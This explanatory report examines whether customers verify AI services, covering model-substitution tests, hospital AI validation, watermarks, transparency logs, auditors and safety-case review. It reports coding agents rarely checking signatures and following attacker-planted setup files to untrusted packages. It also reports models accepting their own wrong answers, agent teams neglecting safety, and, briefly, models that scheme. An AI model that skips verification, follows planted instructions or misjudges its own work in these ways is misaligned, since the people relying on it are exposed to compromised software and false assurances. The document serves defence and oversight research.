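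This method still depends on attestation, because the customer has to verify the protected hardware first. It also needs more precise arithmetic than many providers use. Two computers doing the same calculation correctly can round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to allow small mismatches. Jin and colleagues found that with 16-bit numbers, this allowance could be large enough to hide deliberate tampering, and they recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers. Their default setting was 16-bit, so the safer version may well be slower than their timings suggest.

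### Tests of the answers themselves

Both of these methods need the provider's help. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for AI services, 20 of which protect against a dishonest provider. Customers could use six of those 20 without the provider's cooperation, and only one of the six, model equality testing, tests which model is answering. The customer sends two services the same questions many times and tests whether their answers follow the same statistical pattern.

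Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, have since added another. The customer sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs their own copy of the advertised model over the answers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the copy can measure how surprising it finds each token in an answer. The test gives each answer a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

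An answer from the advertised model should usually score near zero, while one from another model is more likely to contain words the advertised model rarely chooses. But honest providers also use different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes answers more random. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that best centres them, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one set-up, the service failed if more than seven of the 200 answers scored above 3.

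The table compares the error rates of three tests. In the first two rows, which come from trials by Zhang and colleagues, the dishonest services used the wrong model for every request. In the last row they used it for only 10% of requests, which is harder to detect.

| Test | What the customer compares | Honest services flagged | Dishonest services missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool | Answers to special questions, with records of known models | 3.0% | 5.0% |
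| Model equality testing | Answers from two services | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| API-TAIL | Ordinary answers, with the advertised model's own predictions | 6.9% at the worst of 26 endpoints | Typically 1%, but 100% in the hardest case |

In the hardest case for API-TAIL, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. An older release might lack later safety training, so this swap could matter a great deal to a customer relying on a safety test. Model equality testing did worse when only 10% of answers came from the wrong model. After Mei and colleagues adjusted it to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, it detected none of the substitutions in their main comparison.

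False alarms matter more if the customer tests often. Someone who tested the worst of the 26 honest endpoints every month, with new prompts each time, would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Some unusual services fail far more often. API-TAIL flagged one provider, which openly adds its own instructions to every prompt, in 79% of tests on short answers and 99% on longer ones. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the provider questions, but it doesn't prove fraud.

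API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a powerful graphics chip. The harder requirement is a copy of the model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5. For those, a customer can compare a reseller's answers with those of the developer's official service, if they have access to it. Customers of the official service can compare its answers only with its earlier ones, which may show that something has changed but not which model they are getting. They also can't use these tests to check their bills, which for many models include charges for hidden reasoning tokens.

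None of these papers reports how many customers run such tests. The best clue comes from AI researchers, who have more of the necessary skills than most customers. Zhang and colleagues found the addresses of 17 shadow APIs in the code for 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Among 92 projects from two major conferences that used commercial language models, 21 used at least one shadow API. Some of these researchers may have tested the service first, but if many had, shadow APIs would probably not have remained so common.

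A much simpler test would have exposed some of the problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on questions from a medical licensing exam through the official service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Fingerprinting identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, with a close match at two. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the large drop in accuracy, which putting a few hundred exam questions to both services would have revealed. For many customers, testing whether the model does their job well enough is probably more useful than testing its identity.

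### Hospitals testing AI on their own patients

Hospitals have good reason to run that kind of test. A hospital might buy software that warns staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the supplier may have tested it on patients who were younger than the hospital's own or had different illnesses. The hospital can validate the software locally by running it on past records and comparing its warnings with what happened to the patients. Staff can then calculate its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it warned about) and its specificity (the share of other patients for whom it correctly gave no warning). They can also test for bias by comparing error rates between groups, such as how often patients of different races get false warnings.

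This takes enough patients, and staff who can extract and analyse the records. If the software warned about 120 of 200 sepsis cases, its measured sensitivity was 60%, and the true figure is probably between 53% and 67%. A small hospital with 20 cases might also measure 60%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%. To test for bias, it would have to divide those 20 cases into smaller groups.

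In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues used 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey to measure how many test their predictive models. About 65% of the hospitals used such models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% tested them for bias, MedTech Dive reports.

The US health department has since published figures from the 2024 survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). They show that 71% of hospitals were using predictive AI. The table shows how many of those hospitals tested it on their own or their health system's data. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other answers.

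| Type of test | All or most models | Some or few models | Didn't know | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | About 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | About 5% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% | About 3% |

Adding the first two columns shows that 82% of hospitals tested at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 74% tested for bias. These shares barely changed from 2023, when the health department's figures were 80% and 73%. Nong and colleagues' figures of 61% and 44% are close to the department's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models (63% and 44%), so comparing them with the 2024 totals would exaggerate the growth in testing. The shares of hospitals testing all or most of their models did rise in 2024, so hospitals that test seem to be covering more of their models.

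Very few hospitals said they did no testing, but many didn't know whether they did any. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, a doctor who uses them probably doesn't know either.

Of hospitals using AI, 82% reported testing at least some models for accuracy, so at most 18% reported testing for neither accuracy nor bias. The survey report doesn't identify which hospitals tested for neither, but it shows which kinds were least likely to test for each. The figures below are for 2024 and appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

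| Type of hospital | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a group of hospitals | 76% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |
| Uses the leading supplier of patient-record systems | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 45% |

Belonging to a group makes a much bigger difference than size. One reason may be that a group can test a model once for all its hospitals. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes even if its own staff had never run a test and its patients were a small part of the data. The categories also overlap. Independent hospitals may be more likely to use smaller suppliers, for example, so the table can't separate their effects.

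Hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to test their models, according to Healthcare Dive's report on Nong and colleagues' study. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test them too, while those using models from their patient-record supplier tested less. A hospital that buys a model is in the position of an ordinary customer, and in 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had at least one model from their patient-record supplier. The overall figures may therefore overstate how often hospitals test the models they buy.

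All these figures are self-reported by hospitals, and they measure the third step of verification, running the check. About half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded. The survey didn't cover how well hospitals ran the tests or whether they stopped using models that failed. 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as responsible for evaluating models. This could mean that several people evaluate each model carefully, or that each leaves the work to the others.

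### Labels and watermarks on AI-generated media

Someone looking at a picture online has far fewer ways to check it. Some AI tools attach a signed record to each file they make, identifying the program that produced it. The main standard for these records is Content Credentials. To check one, software has to find the record, verify its signature, determine whether the signer is trusted, and confirm that the picture still matches the hash in the record. Viewers can't do this by eye, so they depend on a website or app to do it and display the result.

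The record is easy to lose because a screenshot copies the picture but not the data attached to it, and a website may remove that data when it resizes an upload. The picture then looks the same as one that never had a label. A valid label can therefore show that a picture came from an AI tool, but a missing label doesn't show that a photographer took it.

A watermark is harder to remove by accident because it is part of the content. In one method for text, described by Zhou and colleagues, the AI system uses each word to divide the possible next words into a "green list" and the rest, and then favours the green ones. (It actually works with tokens rather than words.) A reader won't notice, but a detector that knows how to recreate the lists can count the green words and calculate:

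z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of words on the green list. If half of all words are green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a z of 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. A 20-word comment with the same share of green words would have 13, and about 13% of unmarked comments of that length would have at least that many, so the method is of little use for short posts. Even with 200-word texts, a platform that scanned ten million written by humans could wrongly flag more than 100 of them.

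Each detector also works only for a particular watermark. A platform that wanted to label all AI-generated text would need a detector for every company's watermark, and would still miss text from models that don't use one. Google's SynthID-Text is already in use in a public chatbot, but its detector can't detect another company's watermark.

People can also defeat some watermarks on purpose. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers sent a watermarked model enough prompts to learn how its watermark worked. They could then remove the watermark from AI text or add it to text that the model hadn't written. A reader who trusted a watermark detector might blame an AI company for something a person wrote.

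The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark, and Chinese rules also require labels. If companies comply, many more files will carry labels, but software still has to read them and someone has to see the result. The research that Zhou and colleagues review shows how well watermarks can work, but not how often platforms look for them or readers use a detector. Counts of labelled files, like counts of signed packages, will measure publication rather than checking.

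### Stakes, resources, duty and ease

Hospitals show that most organisations will check an AI system when they have trained staff and a mistake could kill someone. But high stakes are not enough, since independent hospitals are far less likely to test their models than hospitals that belong to a group, even though a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous in both. Money and shared staff seem to explain more of the difference, although the survey can't prove it.

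Whether customers run a check also depends on how easy it is. Hospitals test for bias less often than for accuracy. The same staff could use many of the same records for both, but a bias test needs more patients and reliable information about which group each belongs to. An inexpensive check can still be hard to run. A model-identity test can cost a few cents, but few customers have the weights, the graphics chip and the statistical knowledge to run it. Reading a content label should take no effort if the platform displays it, but viewers can do little if the platform doesn't.

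There is less evidence on the effect of a legal duty to check, because labeling laws mostly require companies to publish evidence and don't require recipients to check it. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that requires customers to be able to verify which model handled their request. A legal duty to check might raise the rate, particularly if an inspector asked to see the results. For now, most customers of AI services have no such duty and lack the staff to run checks, so they probably check less often than hospitals do.

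## Moving the check to software, registries and auditors

If customers rarely check a supplier's evidence, the supplier can arrange for the check to happen without them. The customer's software can run it automatically, a registry can run it before publishing anything, outsiders can watch a public log, or an auditor can inspect the supplier. Customers then depend less on the supplier's word, but they must trust whoever does the checking.

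### Default checks in the customer's software

Linux users have relied on default checks for decades, mostly without noticing. Debian's package manager, apt, comes with the distribution's public keys. It downloads a signed file containing the hashes of Debian's package lists, and each list contains the hashes of the packages themselves. By checking the signature and then the hashes, apt can trace every package back to one signature. If the signature fails, apt rejects the new lists unless an administrator overrides it. Users never have to search for a key, a step that often failed with PGP signatures on PyPI. But they have to trust Debian's packagers, who hold the keys and choose what to sign.

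The programming language Go checks packages by default, without requiring their authors to sign anything. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) defines a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. Go projects already kept a file of hashes that would expose any later change to a package, but the go command, which downloads packages, accepted the first download without checking it. It now compares the hash of each new package with the one in the Go checksum database, a public log run by Google, and stops if they differ. The checking rate for public packages should therefore be close to 100% among developers who haven't switched the check off.

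A match doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the code. reverse.put.as' *abusing go infrastructure* (2024) reports that the database held more than 70,000 entries for Homebrew, a project that contained no Go code.

The go command also stops if the database can't supply a hash. Otherwise, an attacker could block the connection to the database and slip in a false package. The rule also blocks legitimate builds that use a company's private packages, which the public database doesn't list, until developers exempt those packages in a setting. Cox and Valsorda wanted a forgotten exemption to be obvious, partly because each failed lookup also sends the name of a private package to Google.

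Developers in a hurry can instead use one setting to turn off the database for every package. Docker suggested something similar when its certificates expired. Exempting only named packages is safer, because the check still covers everything else.

False failures do more harm when a machine must pass the check to run. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. Large AI supercomputers have almost no spare parts running, so widespread false failures could leave a whole machine idle. An operator would be wise to record failures for a while, and fix the causes of false ones, before letting the check block anything.

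Software can also check attestation by default. Before the Signal app sends phone numbers to the server that finds a user's contacts, it checks the server's hardware report. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, point out that this check is brittle, because each change to the server's software requires a matching update to the app. Users also have to trust Signal to write the app honestly, since a service owner could in principle give one person a version that accepts a rogue server.

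### Checks at a gateway

A registry can check a package once for everyone who downloads it, as PyPI does when it rejects uploads with invalid attestations. A company can do the same with a deployment gateway that blocks unsigned software from running on its servers. These checks catch files with missing or broken signatures, and files signed by the wrong person.

Checking signatures doesn't catch an attacker who can produce a valid one. Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias describe three ways to do this in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024). An attacker can steal a maintainer's login, break into the company that confirms the maintainer's identity, or tamper with the signing program so that it signs something extra. They cite real attacks of each kind. Their proposed gateway would require confirmation from several independent identity providers, along with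 evidence from outside the signing program that nobody had altered it. Signing took less than 0.4 seconds in their tests. Somebody still has to choose the providers carefully, because accounts with two providers are not independent if both are linked to the same email address.

No gateway can protect customers from its own operator, who can skip the check or replace a package afterwards. A separate company could do the checking, but customers would then have to trust that company instead.

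*RA-WEBs* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a separate company check websites that run in protected hardware, because ordinary browsers can't check attestations. The paper cites a survey in which 53.1% of respondents said they would stop using a service, or consider stopping, if it made them install extra software. The checking company examines the server and shows the result on its own web page. The design is secure only if the checking company and the website don't collude. In the prototype, users have to click a button to see the result, so part of the check is still manual.

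Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues place the gateway where servers register their web addresses. A server must provide a hardware report that meets a published policy before it can get a certificate for its address. Because the gateway's operator could be dishonest, the gateway also runs in protected hardware and records every policy and report in a public log. People with ordinary browsers would benefit without checking anything, as long as some clients check the reports and expose any cheating.

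A gateway also needs code to read the reports from each kind of hardware. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lets the machine under examination supply this code, which the gateway runs in a sandbox. The sandbox stops faulty code from damaging the gateway, but the code could still approve a bad report. The gateway therefore records the code's hash and, where available, its signer's key, and somebody has to decide which code to accept.

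### How a transparency log exposes changes

A transparency log lets outsiders check the operator's records. Suppose a log has four entries, a, b, c and d. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains:

R₄ = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

Here H is the hash function, and the operator signs the root. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. The customer's software hashes c, combines it with these two hashes, and checks that the result is R₄. The proof stays short as the log grows, and a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes.

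Now suppose the operator adds e, f, g and h. If X is the combined hash of the four new entries, the new root is:

R₈ = H(R₄, X)

Software that has stored R₄ can request X and confirm that the new root fits the old one. This is a consistency proof. If the operator had changed or deleted c, the old root would no longer fit.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one with a malicious package for a chosen victim and one without it for everybody else. Each log would pass consistency checks. But the operator would have to show the victim the false log forever, because the go command stores the last root it received and stops if a new one is inconsistent with it. The two conflicting signed roots would then prove the fraud. Users can expose it sooner by comparing roots, which researchers call gossip. Go users can also reach the database through another organisation's server, so an attacker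 would have to deceive that organisation too.

Web browsers make less use of these proofs. When a certificate authority submits a new certificate to a public log, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually 24 hours. Browsers generally require at least two such promises before they accept a certificate. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) studied five major browsers and found that none checks whether the operator kept the promise. One reason is that asking the log about a certificate would reveal which site the user is visiting.

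A dishonest operator could therefore sign the promise and leave the certificate out, and nobody watching the log would see it. Chrome partly addresses this by auditing a random selection of certificates. Users who have opted in send Google the promises their browsers received, and Google checks them against the logs. Treitz tested these measures with an automated proof tool and found that, without the audits, the system could identify whoever was to blame for a false certificate only if the log's operator was honest. The audits removed the need for that assumption, but a proposed form of gossip did not.

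### Who watches the logs

The proofs show that an entry exists, but not that it is legitimate. A package's maintainer can recognise a release they didn't make, and a website's owner can recognise a certificate they didn't request, but only if they check the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) says the security benefits are "greatly reduced" if nobody monitors new entries. The company has been improving a free tool that alerts maintainers when somebody signs a package in their name.

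Few website owners could download and search whole certificate logs themselves. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) suggests that this difficulty led to the rise of monitoring companies, which alert owners to each new certificate. These companies seem fast enough. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) measured how long one of them, Censys, took to find new certificates in the 11 busiest logs, and the median delay was well within the time the rules allow for publication. But a monitor can't guarantee that it has found every certificate for a site, as *Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023) notes, so a false one may go unnoticed.

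Even experts can fail to check. From February 2024 to August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's widely used internet directory, without the company's permission. Cloudflare operates certificate logs and sells monitoring, but it learned of the certificates from outsiders, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). It found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

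iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes the company as saying "We failed three times." Its alerts didn't work for numerical addresses. They also didn't filter out enough routine certificates, so staff couldn't keep up with reviewing them. Because of this noise, Cloudflare hadn't turned on alerts for all of its own domains. It has since changed its product to leave out certificates that Cloudflare itself manages, according to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*. Customers still have to opt in to the alerts.

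When Go's database opened, The Go Blog expressed hope that the community would run auditors, and at least one developer did. agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes the program Source Spotter, which has checked the database since 2020 for inconsistent roots and for packages with more than one hash. It also rebuilds the Go tools from source code and compares the results with the hashes in the database. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 versions released since Go 1.21.0.

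This protects Go users who have never heard of Source Spotter. But Google could release a program with a hidden flaw and send the matching source code only to Source Spotter, while everyone else gets clean source code. The rebuild would still succeed. Source Spotter's developer therefore publishes the hash of each source file so that other people can compare it with their own copy. Experts don't always use the log either. Valsorda, who helped design it, made a website for reading Go packages that trusts Google's server to send the right files and doesn't yet check them against the log.

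Both outside auditors and users' own devices need to check logs of messaging keys. WhatsApp's log, for example, records each user's public keys. An outside auditor can confirm that the operator hasn't rewritten the record, but can't tell whether a new key belongs to the user's new phone or to an eavesdropper. Only the user's own device can check that, so the app has to look up its owner's entry regularly. Even this check would fail if the operator showed the user one log and the user's friends another. *Fortress* (2026) proposes a log that uses the connections between users to make this harder.

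### Auditors

An auditor can see things that customers can't, such as a supplier's private code. One audit can also serve every customer. The Trusted Computing Group recommends this because nobody can audit every piece of cloud software separately. A review like the one NCC Group did of Google's private AI service takes far more time than most customers could spend.

How carefully auditors check depends partly on who pays them. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements.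 These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much changing who paid mattered on its own.

Most suppliers of AI services choose and pay their own reviewers, as Google did with NCC Group. The reviewers may still be honest, since they have reputations to protect. But before relying on their report, a customer should find out who chose them and whether anyone rechecked a sample of their work.

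Auditors also depend on the supplier for access. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI agent audits private files for people who aren't allowed to see them. The supplier first signs a list of the files' hashes, so it can't swap a file during the audit without detection. However, the auditor can't tell from the list whether the supplier left a file off it. In the prototype, the supplier also chooses the AI model the auditor uses and provides the access key, whereas an independent auditor would choose the model.

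An auditor who is liable to customers for missing an obvious fault has a strong reason to run every check. If the contract lets only the supplier who commissioned the audit make claims, customers have little protection, because that supplier may be happy with a lenient report.

Official rules can require audits, but yearly audits leave long gaps. Root certificate authorities, which browsers trust directly, are audited yearly, according to Treitz. Fina issued unauthorised certificates over about 18 months, and people reading the public logs exposed them. Neither check can replace the other, because a log can show every certificate and an auditor can examine how the authority keeps its keys.

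### AI agents as verifiers

AI agents could make checking much less work, since they can read the instructions and run a verifier in minutes. But tests in 2026 suggest that they rarely do so unless told to.

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked AI assistants to install six research programs. Most copies of the programs came with evidence such as a signature, an attestation or an SBOM, and some of the signatures and attestations came from the wrong signer. In nine of 1,920 trials (0.5%) across three models, the assistant opened some of this evidence before deciding whether to install. The assistants never took the third step, running a command to verify the evidence.

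More expensive models did no better in a smaller test. Across 194 trials of three leading models, the assistant opened the evidence first only once and never verified it. Claude Fable 5, which cost about $1 per trial, never opened the evidence in 50 trials. Making the assistant ask for approval before each command didn't help either, but a script granted every request, so the study doesn't show what a careful person would have done.

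These figures measure what agents do when asked only to install something. They don't show that agents can't verify a signature. The test computers also had no internet connection, so the agents couldn't check anything against an online log.

Agents may also follow an attacker's instructions. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents ordinary-looking projects whose setup files pointed to misspelled packages, untrusted download sites or versions with known flaws. Most agents spotted obvious misspellings but missed the untrusted sites.

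The results depended on both the model and its harness, the program that runs the model's commands. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided one untrusted source in all ten runs in the Claude Code harness, but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. With a different source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all ten runs in Claude Code and passed all ten in Copilot CLI. So a customer who knows only which model an agent uses can't predict whether the agent will catch an attack.

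In 270 runs, no agent refused a package version with a known flaw. Opus in Claude Code usually mentioned the flaw, but only after installing the package. Telling Sonnet to check versions for known flaws raised its refusals from two in ten to ten in ten. Instructions about untrusted sources had no such effect on how other models handled versions, so an instruction may help only with the danger it names.

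Bagmar and Saraf then wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each installation command before the harness runs it. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they had designed it for, and wrongly flagged five of PyPI's 1,000 most-downloaded packages. Every agent had refused the one attack it missed, an error message recommending an unrelated package. Combining an ordinary program that always runs with an agent that can judge unusual cases may therefore work better than using either alone. Attackers who knew the program's rules could probably get around some of them.

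Adding more AI verifiers helps less if they make the same mistakes, as with customers who all run the same faulty program. Suppose each verifier misses 36% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, three verifiers together miss under 5%. But suppose 20% of all faults lie in a blind spot that every verifier shares, and each verifier independently misses a fifth of the remaining faults. Each one still misses 36%, but three together now miss about 21%.

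| Number of verifiers | Missed by all, if mistakes are independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 13% | 23% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 20.6% |

Adding verifiers cannot bring the last column below 20%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this a blind-spot ceiling. It cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when somebody else presented them.

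Using a different model helps, but researchers disagree about how much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the defects found by two reviewers overlapped by 52.2% when both used the same model and by 37% to 46% when they used different ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is more hopeful. It found that the mistakes of three leading models from different companies overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, because they measure overlap in wrong judgments rather than in defects found.

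The case against letting a model check its own work is stronger. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge more than 20,000 wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'.

Agents can also leave checks to each other, much as customers do. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built software to detect sepsis under two goals that they couldn't both meet, catching nearly every case and keeping costs low. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by a manager and eight coding agents than for software built by one agent. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system for safety problems and more likely to ignore problems outside their own part of the job.

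Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

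## How to judge a safety case that relies on customers checking

Suppose an AI company's safety case argues that "customers can verify that our servers run the model that passed the safety tests, so they are protected from untested models." This protection depends on whether customers actually verify the model, so a reviewer has to work out what the company has assumed about its customers.

### The missing premises

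To get from "customers can verify" to "customers are protected", the company needs all of these premises:

- The evidence reaches the customer.
- The customer, or software acting for them, runs the verifier.
- The verifier rejects evidence from a server that runs an untested model, even if someone has forged that evidence.
- When the check fails, the customer stops before any harm occurs.
- The customer is the person at risk, or has a good reason to protect whoever is.
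- All of this remains true when the company changes its model, server software or verifier.

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must argue for an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and must specify the conditions under which the argument is valid. A company that writes "our service offers attestation" has only described its product. Zhou and colleagues add that claims about an AI service must state which of its layers they cover. Venice's attestation, for example, didn't cover the model, so it couldn't support the argument above even if every customer checked it.

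A carefully worded claim can be overstated when somebody else cites it. Schnabl and colleagues accurately describe a design that enables users to "verify interaction with a compliant AI model". But if a company cited their paper to show that its users *are* interacting with a compliant model, it would be adding premises the paper doesn't supply, such as that users run the check.

Every safety case contains simplifications, and "customers verify" may sometimes be an acceptable one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing such simplifications down and asking whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. It may not matter that hardly anyone checks a chatbot that suggests recipes, but if a service handles medical records, a reviewer should ask for figures on how many customers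 check it.

### The chance that a check protects one customer

Suppose the supplier has published its evidence and a customer is about to receive a faulty service. The chance that the check protects this customer is:

P = r × c × v × a

Here r is the probability that the customer receives the evidence, and c is the probability that they run the verifier if they receive it. v is the probability that the verifier detects the fault if they run it, and a is the probability that they stop in time if it detects the fault. The table compares two invented cases.

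| Step | Manual check | Default check that fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence received (r) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Verifier run (c) | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Fault detected (v) | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Customer stops in time (a) | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Customer protected (P) | About 10% | About 92% |

If the fault reached 1,000 customers, about 900 would be unprotected with the manual check and about 80 with the default one.

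P can't be higher than the lowest of the four probabilities. A supplier that relies on the manual check could perfect every other step and still protect only 20% of customers. Doubling the checking rate would raise P from 10% to 20%, while persuading everyone who sees a failed check to stop would raise it only to 14%. Even the default check may not be good enough, because protecting 99% of customers with four equally reliable steps would require each step to work about 99.75% of the time.

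Each probability in the formula has to describe the people who got through the previous step, so rates from different studies may not fit together. Chrome's 70% adherence rate came from ordinary users whose browser ran the check for them. Engineers who install a verifier themselves might be more careful, or they might be more confident that they can safely ignore a warning.

The probabilities also depend on the fault. Phala's verifier didn't check certain signatures, so when one of those was forged, v and P were both zero, however many customers ran the verifier. A reviewer should calculate P separately for each fault that the safety case covers. If an attacker can tell who checks, c should be the rate of checking among the customers the attacker would target, which may be close to zero.

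An average v of 0.95 can also hide the risk of a shared bug, which would let the fault reach every customer at once. A safety case about large-scale harm has to address that risk separately.

Without a published checking rate, a reviewer may have to guess c for a manual check. If the reviewer can say only that c is between 1% and 20%, and the other figures in the table stay the same, P is between 0.5% and 10%. The safety case should then rely on the lower figure, 0.5%.

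### Whose harm the check can prevent

A check works best when it protects the customer who runs it, such as a law firm that wants to keep a client's contract secret.

Customers' checks protect other people much less than they protect the customers themselves. Suppose a provider accidentally removes the filter that stops its model from writing phishing emails. Attestation fails because the server's software no longer matches the approved version. Most customers' programs stop, but a fraudster who wants the unfiltered model keeps using it. The 92% of customers who stopped weren't going to send phishing emails, so their stopping doesn't help the fraudster's victims. To protect the victims, the provider needs a control that works without the customer's cooperation, such as a server that shuts down if it isn't running the approved software.

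Many customers are honest but have less to lose from using the wrong model than the people it affects. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loans may not want to treat applicants unfairly, but the applicants suffer most if the model is the wrong one. The bank has a stronger reason to check if it would have to pay compensation.

In the formula, *a* should count only the customers who stop soon enough to prevent the harm. A signed receipt comes too late to protect the prompt, and if an AI agent has already deleted files or made a payment, learning that it ran on the wrong model doesn't undo the damage.

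Some harms come from the approved model itself. For example, the model might scheme, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If the safety tests missed this, customers' checks won't catch it, even when run correctly, because they only confirm that the customer has the approved model.

### Evidence that customers check

A supplier's client program could count how often it runs the verifier, how often the check fails and how often a failed check stops the request. This telemetry would measure c and give some evidence about a. But it would omit customers who write their own programs and those who send plain requests without checking. Telemetry can also compromise customers' privacy by revealing when each one uses the service. Worse, it can reveal which customers never check, so a dishonest supplier would know whom to cheat.

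The program can hide individual answers with a survey technique called randomised response. Each day it tosses a virtual coin. If the coin lands heads, it reports truthfully whether it ran the check. If the coin lands tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If y is the share of programs that report "yes", the share that checked is:

c = 2y − 0.5

If 35% of customers report "yes", about 20% checked. The supplier learns the overall rate but can't be sure about any one customer from a single report. Daily reports from the same customer would gradually reveal whether that customer checks, so each customer should report only occasionally.

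A contract can require customers to run the verifier and to stop using the service if the check fails. This shows that customers have a duty to check, but not that they do, and a supplier has little reason to enforce the term against customers who pay on time. After a breach, the term may mostly help the supplier, who can blame the customer for not checking. A stronger contract would let an independent auditor inspect a sample of customers' logs. The logs might show the auditor who uses the service, when and for what, so customers would need to agree to the inspection and remove anything confidential.

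Independent testers can measure v without any customer data. They can give a verifier an old report, a forged signature, a report on unapproved software or a report that covers somebody else's key, and see what it accepts. If the verifier rejects all 300 randomly chosen examples of one kind of fault, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such faults. The result doesn't apply to faults the testers didn't think of, or to customers who run a different version or turn off a setting. If the testers find a gap, they should give the developer time to fix it before they publish, because attackers could use it.

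A drill can measure all four steps together. In a drill, the supplier deliberately sends an invalid attestation to customers who have agreed to take part. The server stays genuine and protected, so customers who carry on don't put their data at risk. A drill could work like this:

1. Customers agree to take part at some time in the next six months, without knowing the dates.
2. An independent organiser draws up a random schedule and puts its hash in a transparency log. The supplier then can't pass off a real failure as a drill.
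3. On the chosen day, the server sends the invalid attestation.
4. The organiser counts how many customers send no prompt and how many report the problem. Comparing this with ordinary days shows how many would have sent nothing anyway.

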